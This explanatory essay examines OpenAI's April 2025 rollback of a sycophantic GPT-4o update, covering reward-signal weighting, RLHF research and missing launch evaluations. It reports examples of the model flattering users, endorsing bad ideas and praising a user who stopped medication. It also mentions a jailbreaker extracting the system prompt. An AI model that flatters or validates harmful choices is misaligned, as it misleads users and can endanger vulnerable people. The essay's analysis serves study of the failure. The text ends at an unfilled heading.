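# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Rollback and Behavioral Launch Criteria

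## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

In late April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), so it answered anyone who had not picked another model. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained on social media over the weekend, and on Monday, April 28, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. The company then published two post-mortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, briefly states what went wrong and what the company meant to do about it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, explains in much more detail how the company trains, tests and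 approves its models.

OpenAI wrote in its May 2 post that it had tested the update before launch and the results had generally looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked the behavior that users noticed almost immediately. The episode matters beyond this one update because it raises the question of what release processes miss when they test what a model can do but not what it tends to do.

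OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users, so a behavior that appeared for only one user in a thousand could have affected half a million people. Some users had chosen other models, and neither of OpenAI's post-mortems estimated how many conversations went wrong. The 500 million figure is therefore an upper limit on exposure and gives little indication of harm.

### How the model behaved

Some of the examples are funny. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". CNN (2025) reported on a user who invented a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The user claimed to have saved a toaster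 by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that the choice was not wrong and just revealed that the user valued the toaster more than the animals.

The same readiness to approve is more troubling when the user seems to be ill. VentureBeat (2025) printed an exchange posted by an X account that often criticizes AI. In the prompt, the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left home because their family was responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user's strength and courage and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Bloomberg with another case, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations for a user who feigned an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked it to celebrate that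 state.

All four prompts look like jokes or tests, and people who post screenshots pick the striking ones, so the examples show that the model would answer this way but not how often it did. The eating-disorder case differs from the rest because the user asked outright for affirmations, and the model carried out that harmful request. In the toaster case, the model praised the user's decision without being asked to.

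Less dramatic reports from ordinary use are in some ways better evidence. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025), a reporter at Fortune, described asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts. She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate, which is the kind of feedback a flattered user loses.

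The strongest evidence is OpenAI's own admission, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its main product. On April 29, OpenAI called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and conceded that such interactions could cause distress. On May 2, it described a broader problem, writing that the model had aimed to please users not only through flattery but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It linked this behavior to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct, which it called safety concerns.

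That wider description includes conversations without compliments, which a search for effusive praise would probably miss. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user whose friend had been asking ChatGPT about a troubled relationship. According to this second-hand account, the chatbot used to give good relationship advice but now confirmed every negative thought and recommended breaking up.

### How OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model

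The name "GPT-4o" covered a series of models, though users would have seen the same label throughout. OpenAI calls its ongoing improvements to the models in ChatGPT "mainline updates". It counted five major updates to GPT-4o since the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, focused on personality and helpfulness.

Each of these updates involves new post-training. A developer first builds a base model by training it on a large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape how the model answers, and OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them. Training then makes higher-scoring responses more likely and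 lower-scoring ones less likely.

The scores come from what OpenAI calls reward signals. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts, and OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behavior. It also calls choosing the right set of signals a difficult question. Training can therefore work as designed and still produce a model that pleases people too much if the weights are slightly off.

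For a mainline update, OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. Adjustments that each look like an improvement may produce unwanted behavior when combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that this had happened in April, and that one of the adjustments involved was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

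OpenAI can also steer a model without training, through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Rewriting this prompt is much faster than retraining the model, but it does not change the tendencies the model acquired in training.

### Sycophancy, warmth and honest agreement

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects popular dictionary definitions of "sycophant," most of which describe someone who insincerely flatters the powerful for personal advantage. When applied to a language model, "sycophancy" means a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interests, without implying any motive.

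The difficulty lies in telling this apart from good manners. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which a response must meet before it counts as sycophantic:

- The user has given a cue, openly or by implication: a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves.
- The response moves toward that cue, by endorsing it, by praising without grounds, or by proceeding as if a doubtful premise were true.
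- The move costs something in honesty or judgment, such as a missing correction, a premise left unexamined or a confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

The message about radio signals shows how the conditions work. The cue is the writer's belief about the family. ChatGPT moved toward that belief when it congratulated the writer on standing up for themselves, and the reply was worse for it because it never questioned the signals or the decision to stop medication. A reply that acknowledged how frightening the experience must be and urged the writer to call a doctor could have been just as kind without meeting the third condition. Politeness and empathy are therefore not sycophantic in themselves, and neither is changing an answer when the user brings better evidence.

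The third condition matters most, and applying it requires judging what a good answer would have contained. Li and colleagues have tried their scheme only in a 48-item pilot, and they present the result as preliminary.

Agreement also needs to be distinguished from praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an arithmetic example in which the right answer is 6, the user claims it is 5, and the model answers 5, although it would have answered 6 without the user's claim. That is sycophantic agreement. If the user had claimed 6 and the model had agreed, the agreement would have been genuine. The two replies could be worded identically, so a reader can distinguish them only by checking the facts. Praise varies separately from agreement, because a model can call users fantastic before giving either a right or a wrong answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of the excessive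 praise it measured was for what users had produced, which is also what Goldman encountered with her outline.

Researchers broadly agree that a model should not change its judgment to suit the user. They are less sure about warmth and validation that leave the judgment intact. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) treats this "social" sycophancy as acceptable or not depending on context, which seems right. Encouragement that suits a beginner's first poem may do harm when given for a business plan backed by someone's savings. The April update showed both kinds of sycophancy, but a test built on arithmetic problems like the one above would have caught only the changes in judgment.

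### The rule that was already in force

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before the update. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and the version then in force, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of April 11, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The rule was recent, and when OpenAI published the expanded Spec, The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the guidance responded to criticism of over-agreeable AI.

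For objective questions, the rule requires that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may empathize with a user's stance, but it should not adopt that stance merely to agree. For subjective questions, such as a request to critique someone's work, it should give constructive feedback and act as what OpenAI calls "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The rule also prohibits white lies told to make a person feel better.

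One of the worked examples in the Spec is a user's haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation gives pleasant, specific praise for the vivid image and the choice of details. The approved reply praises them too, but also suggests a sensory detail and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The two replies are about equally warm, and the rejected one is at fault for leaving out the suggestion and the comment on form.

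So the update broke a stated rule. The day before the rollback was complete, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. But the Spec is a target for training, and OpenAI concedes in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

The rule is a user-level default in the Spec, which means that a user or developer can switch it off by asking explicitly, but hints and context are not enough. Someone can ask for a flattering birthday tribute, for example, but the rule forbids unrequested flattery.

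### Capability, propensity and release gates

The distinction between capability and propensity is central to this episode. A model that can write a convincing birthday tribute on request has the capability to flatter, while one that flatters a user who only wanted comments on an outline has a propensity to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Knowing that a model can criticize a weak outline is little help in predicting whether it will.

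Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they take a standard model from educational testing. A test-taker with ability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steeply it rises. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, each task has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the formula multiplies two such curves:

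$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The chance of a good result rises as $\theta$ passes the lower limit, stays high inside an ideal band, and falls above the upper limit.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues name sycophancy as a propensity, although their experiments covered four others, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. Applied to the April update, this would roughly mean that a model with too little inclination to agree argues with users who are right, while one with too much approves of the soggy cereal cafe. A company deciding on a release therefore has to set an upper limit for agreeableness, which it doesn't have to do for mathematics, where a higher score is better.

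They also have to decide what happens when a model exceeds it. A release gate is a check whose result can stop a release. Suppose a team gives a new model a thousand mediocre outlines, asks for comments, and counts the replies that hide the weaknesses. That count is only a measurement unless the team will hold the model back when it exceeds an agreed figure. In April 2025 OpenAI did have gates, which it called blocking evaluations, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. It had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it promised only after the rollback to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

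## How the training changes made the model flatter its users

In its May 2 post, OpenAI named three of the training changes that may together have made the model sycophantic. The company wanted ChatGPT to make better use of user feedback and memory (what it can draw on from a person's earlier conversations) and to learn from fresher data. OpenAI didn't identify the other changes.

The company described a mechanism for only one of the three changes, the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and a model rewarded for their approval will tend to agree more.

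OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't say what this signal measured, or how much weight it had before and after the update. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would compete with it directly, since both feed into the same score. It is much less clear how fresher data or better memory would weaken it, and OpenAI didn't explain.

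OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and hedged most of its steps. Developers usually test such a claim with an ablation, in which they retrain the model with one change left out and everything else the same. If the flattery disappeared without the thumbs reward but remained without the fresher data, the thumbs reward would be the more likely cause. OpenAI reported no ablation in its post, so outsiders have no measurements to check the explanation against, though it is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know.

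It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as something it already used to teach its models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who wrote about both post-mortems on his blog, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. Both could be true if earlier models learned from the ratings less directly, for example through fine-tuning on answers that OpenAI used the ratings to pick. The difference between the two methods matters, though this explanation is a guess.

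The New York Times got a more definite account from inside the company than OpenAI's own. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room on the Monday after the release, reviewed the parts of the update and traced the problem to a single cause, which was giving too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. The reporters don't describe the tests behind this conclusion, so it is no better documented than OpenAI's version.

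### The reward mix in numbers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to turn several signals into one score. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but it does speak of relative weights, so a weighted sum is a natural way to picture it:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

Each $r$ is the score that one signal gives to a response, and each $w$ is the weight of that signal. With only a primary signal and a thumbs signal, and weights that add up to 1, this becomes

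$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model drafts two replies, one candid and one flattering. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total at $w = 0.2$ | Total at $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

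The candid reply leads by $0.3(1-w) - 0.5w$, or $0.3 - 0.8w$. This lead reaches zero at $w = 0.375$, and above that weight training pushes the model toward flattery. The primary signal still carries 62.5 percent of the weight at the crossover, so the thumbs signal can change the outcome without having most of the weight. This can happen even if the primary signal works as before and still scores the candid reply 0.3 higher, because that score counts for less. This may be what OpenAI meant by weakened influence.

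The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless alone can together erase candor's lead. If the lead again starts at 0.3 and each of three changes removes 0.12, it falls to 0.18 after one change, 0.06 after any two, and −0.06 after all three. A team that tested every change alone, and even every pair, would find candor ahead each time. Testing adjustments independently before combining them, as OpenAI does, would not reveal such a problem until the combined model existed.

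The example also suggests that OpenAI's account and the employees' account may both be right. With all three changes in place, removing any one of them moves the lead from −0.06 back to 0.06. A team that removed the thumbs reward and saw the flattery stop could therefore reasonably blame that reward, even though the other two changes had contributed just as much. The effects of real changes may not simply add up. The lead would also vary by prompt, and the model would start to flatter first on prompts where candor's lead had been smallest.

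Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to. This fits neither account very well. Either some of the cause predates the changes OpenAI listed for April, or some of those changes were already in effect in March.

### Earlier warnings

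OpenAI couldn't have known the right weights in advance, but the general risk was familiar. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The concern centered on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite work going back to Perez and colleagues (2022) that found sycophancy tends to increase with model size. They add that it often increases during preference-based training, which developers rely on to make models behave better.

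*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. It also examined preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. OpenAI said something similar about thumbs ratings in May 2025, about a year and a half after the paper first appeared.

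Shapira and colleagues point out that most of this evidence was observational. It showed that sycophancy often increased during preference training, but did not separate the effect of a biased reward from the effect of the training algorithm.

### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues try to supply the missing mechanism. They let $A(x,y)$ measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly a response $y$ endorses the stance that a user conveys in a prompt $x$. The sycophancy of a model $\pi$ is its average endorsement over prompts whose stance is false:

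$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big].$$

This is narrower than what OpenAI described in April because it leaves out unearned praise and emotional validation when the user has made no false claim. The reasoning about rewards would also apply to those behaviors if someone could measure them.

RLHF usually raises the reward while keeping the model close to where it started. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

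$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. A small difference in reward can therefore change behavior a lot. Take the business plan again, and suppose that the model flattered in 20 percent of its replies before training and that $\beta$ is 10. At a thumbs weight of 0.2 the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower, and training cuts its share to about 6 percent. At a weight of 0.5 it scores only 0.1 higher, yet its share doubles to about 40 percent.

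Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher over the starting model's agreeing responses than over its correcting responses. Under light pressure, this reduces to the agreeing responses having the higher average reward. When the reward mixes several signals, the gap in average reward is the weighted sum of the gaps in the separate signals, so adding up margins, as in the example above, is a fair approximation when pressure is light.

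Heavy optimization pressure is riskier because the exponential weighting then gives most of the influence to the highest-scoring responses. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make the model agree more often, even when the reward favors correction on average. Training has little agreement to amplify, though, if the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false claim.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They convert raters' preferences in those pairs into log-odds and average them. If the average favors agreement, so does the reward, assuming that the reward model can represent the preferences accurately. The average can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few lopsided votes for correction can outweigh many mild votes for agreement. The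 bias need not favor one political side, since raters could prefer agreement with users who hold opposite views.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more frequent on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less frequent on the rest.

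On most prompts, the reward favored correction, and optimizing harder made the model more honest. Whether human feedback teaches flattery therefore depends on which prompts it covers and whether the ratings on those prompts favor flattery or correction.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A,$$

on prompts with a false stance only. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest $\lambda$ that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that it moves the model as little as possible from what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the invented example with a thumbs weight of 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 closes the gap. It would return flattery to its original 20 percent, though, and not remove it.

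They didn't test this penalty but point to Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among answers. OpenAI later used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. Sycophancy is hard to detect in practice because users often imply a stance without stating it, and soft endorsement looks a lot like neutrality. A model trained against a faulty detector may also learn to exploit its errors.

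### How strongly people prefer agreement

The theory does not specify how biased real preference data is. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured this bias in three collections of human judgments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The grader matched expert judgments on 92.9 percent of 99 held-out examples.

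The table gives the chance that the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

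Overall, the preference for agreement is weak. The most common outcome in every dataset was a tie, and much of the preference appeared where the user deserved agreement, such as after making a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that people like flattery and models learn it from them. They audited the labels but didn't train models on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce. The theory of amplification gives some reason to worry about even a weak preference.

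The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims stands out, and it comes from the setting most like ChatGPT's. Visitors to that site vote on responses in open-ended use, much as ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a response that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, and the comparison between datasets doesn't settle it, since the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. But if they are right, thumbs ratings are about the worst source of feedback for catching a user's own mistakes, because the user has a stake in an idea like the soggy cereal cafe and a hired annotator does not.

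Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't remove the problem. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which could avoid human raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness still rewarded validating users' views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

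The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on each rubric, and separately on a counterpart rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of cases, compared with 36.93 percent for their counterparts. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at almost 6 points. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to emphasize a value can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often it does.

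OpenAI's April update aimed partly to make the model's default personality more intuitive, and the company acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its primary reward signal included rubrics that rewarded such qualities. If it did, the signal that restrained sycophancy might also have rewarded some of it.

### What Meta found when it tried thumbs

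The closest thing to independent evidence on thumbs ratings comes from a product with a different purpose, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined these characters. Meta openly optimized them to be engaging, so its engineers had a strong reason to use whatever users responded to.

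Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both predictions correlated well with Meta's main reward model, which learned from the judgments of trained annotators, so the user signals seemed suitable for comparing finished models. But the researchers concluded that these signals should not be optimized directly in reinforcement learning, because a model could raise its predicted ratings without giving better answers.

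They give four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the signal favors long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduced the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by activity. A prediction model can therefore score well by recognizing a romantic role-play, say, without judging the quality of the reply.
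- Satisfaction with earlier replies affects the predicted rating of the latest one.

These observations come from production, and the report gives no figures for them. They help explain OpenAI's difficulty because none of the four depends on users liking flattery. Even if users never consciously rewarded praise, a model could learn to add pleasantries simply because people press the feedback button when saying goodbye.

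Meta kept the thumbs-up predictions but limited their role. Its engineers generated several candidate answers to a prompt, ranked them using the predictions as one of the scores, and fine-tuned the model on the best ones. The model could learn from popular answers this way without being directly optimized to raise its predicted rating. OpenAI may have used this less direct method before April.

A failed release had also made Meta cautious. For the twelfth version of its model, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test that followed, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats an unusually high score, or a wide gap between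 the two reward models, as a warning. This failure involved the main reward models rather than the thumbs predictions, but it shows the same risk of optimizing a learned reward past the point where it tracks what people want.

### The role of memory

OpenAI had seen cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, took this as a sign that it might be part of the problem.

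OpenAI's account does not distinguish between two ways memory can matter. Training can change how readily a model uses remembered details about a person. Those details are also in the model's context during a conversation, and they may encourage agreement regardless of how the model was trained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this second effect with 3,298 messages written for invented users and designed to elicit agreement. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

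Placing a profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April episode. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. A long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while long personal conversations increased it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

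The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, as may often happen when memory is used in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their study a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in deployed products. Their results suggest that memory's effect may be broader than OpenAI had evidence for in May 2025, but they do not show that memory caused the sycophancy in the April update.

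Meta's engineers saw a related effect of past conversation during training. They removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. But the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages. If tone carries over in the same way, a flattering exchange could make the next reply more flattering even with a well-chosen reward.

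### Was the system prompt to blame?

During the rollback, many people attributed the flattery to the system prompt, a simpler explanation than the training changes. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced a first fix, writing that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had captured the system prompt before and after the fix, and a well-known jailbreaker, who gets chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, had saved both versions.

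In the older prompt, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference and to "try to match the user's vibe". In the replacement, OpenAI told it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". When the two are compared, the older wording seems to fully explain the flattery, and Willison at first presented it as the cause.

He then added a correction. OpenAI had said that the line about the user's vibe didn't cause the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If the line was there before the behavior changed, it can't explain the change on its own. This argument is stronger than OpenAI's denial because it doesn't depend on the company's word.

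An instruction not to flatter can suppress a tendency that a model acquired in training, so the fact that the new prompt helped doesn't show that the old one was at fault. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it restored the earlier model. If the wording had been the whole problem, the company could have left the new model in place.

The prompt may still have contributed. A model newly trained to please users might follow an old instruction to match their mood more closely than its predecessor did, which would reconcile McLaughlin's remark with the later correction. OpenAI could test this by running the old and new models under both prompts and comparing the answers, but neither of its post-mortems includes this comparison.

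## Why the evaluations and A/B tests looked good

OpenAI put the update through several rounds of checks before releasing it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then gave those versions to some of ChatGPT's users, and the one known internally as HH stood out.

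The table follows OpenAI's May 2 list of checks but omits the hands-on trials by expert testers, some of whom did feel something was off. OpenAI explained only why the offline evaluations and A/B tests missed the problem, so the other entries in the last column are inferences.

| Check | What goes in | What it measures | Could a bad result stop a launch? | Why the update passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
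| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | In practice yes, because low scorers dropped out | The prompts weren't broad or deep enough to reveal sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations: misuse | Harmful requests | Whether the model helps a malicious user do direct harm | Yes | Flattering an ordinary user isn't misuse |
| Safety evaluations: high-stakes topics | Questions about subjects such as suicide and health | How the model answers them | OpenAI doesn't say | Many users who got harmful approval hadn't asked a health question |
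| Hallucination and deception tests | OpenAI doesn't say | How the model itself misbehaves | Mostly no | They didn't target sycophancy, and OpenAI used them mainly to track progress |
| Frontier-risk tests | Potentially frontier models | Ability to help with severe harm, such as cyberattacks or bioweapons | Yes | Flattery adds no such ability, and OpenAI may not have run them on a routine update |
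| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) | Frontier models and risky new products | Resistance to known harms, and signs of new ones | Yes | OpenAI may not have run it on a routine update |
| Small A/B tests | Real conversations with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | In practice yes, because OpenAI used them to choose between candidates | The users liked the model |

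### Blocking a launch and tracking progress

OpenAI's blocking evaluations focused on malicious users. It ran other evaluations mainly to track problems from one version to the next, and staff could still release a model that scored badly on those.

OpenAI was working to extend its tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it had used them "more to track overall progress" than to block a launch directly. So although OpenAI would have held back a model that helped a stranger build a bomb, it could still have launched one that misled users more often than its predecessor.

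One practical reason for treating misuse and sycophancy differently is that misuse tests are easier to turn into pass-or-fail checks. The right response to a request for a nerve agent recipe is to refuse, whoever is asking. Flattering replies are harder to score because they usually contain nothing forbidden. Telling someone that a soggy cereal cafe "has potential" is a fault only when compared with a better answer.

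OpenAI's monitoring of conversations also focused on bad actors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The tests on suicide and health were the most relevant to the fault. OpenAI described them as covering users' questions about these topics, but the person in the radio-signals exchange announced that they had already stopped taking their medication. A model could give sound advice to someone weighing that decision and still congratulate someone who had already made it. This is only a possible explanation for why the tests missed the fault, because OpenAI hasn't published its prompts.

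Frontier-risk tests measure whether a model is capable of helping to cause severe harm. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, mentions tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. Such tests are valuable, but they don't measure how likely a model is to flatter users. Adler concludes that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests".

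A candidate model could therefore be rejected because it was weak at coding, unsafe if criminals used it, or unpopular with users, but no automated check could reject it for being sycophantic.

### What the offline evaluations left out

An evaluation can reveal sycophancy only if its prompts give the model something to agree with. A plain math problem doesn't, so a model's math score can improve without showing that the model has also become more sycophantic.

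In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) show how much a model's results depend on the setup. They created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts, while the fourth had no special instructions. They tested general knowledge with questions that contained no user opinion. To test sycophancy, they asked each assistant questions from a test of truthfulness and then repeatedly challenged its answers. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9 percent of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable one 8.7 percent. A company that asked each question only once could miss most of that difference.

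OpenAI's list of offline evaluations includes personality, and the company said that the evaluations of behavior in particular had looked good. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes the offline evaluations as public capability tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and similar private ones. That description leaves out the evaluations of behavior, so it doesn't fully explain the good results.

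OpenAI hasn't described those behavior tests. They may have rewarded the same qualities that training had mistakenly rewarded. A grader using a rubric like the supportiveness rubric that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined would count more validation as an improvement. Another possibility is that the tests covered other parts of the model's personality and included few prompts that invited flattery. Both explanations fit OpenAI's admission that its offline evaluations weren't "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy, which the Model Spec discourages.

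OpenAI had extensive evaluations for some of its other rules, including privacy, disallowed content and which instructions take priority when they conflict. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI needs a test for everything in the Spec that a model might fail to do. That would have helped here, because the rule against sycophancy came with worked examples. OpenAI could have given each candidate model the Spec's haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room and checked whether the reply mentioned the syllable count.

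Testing every written rule wouldn't catch a fault that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has a wider habit of testing for particular problems rather than for worrying behavior in general. He suggests that staff try to imagine what else could soon go wrong and design tests for it. Sycophancy, however, was already in the Spec in April 2025, so staff didn't need to imagine it to test for it.

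### Research that stayed outside the release process

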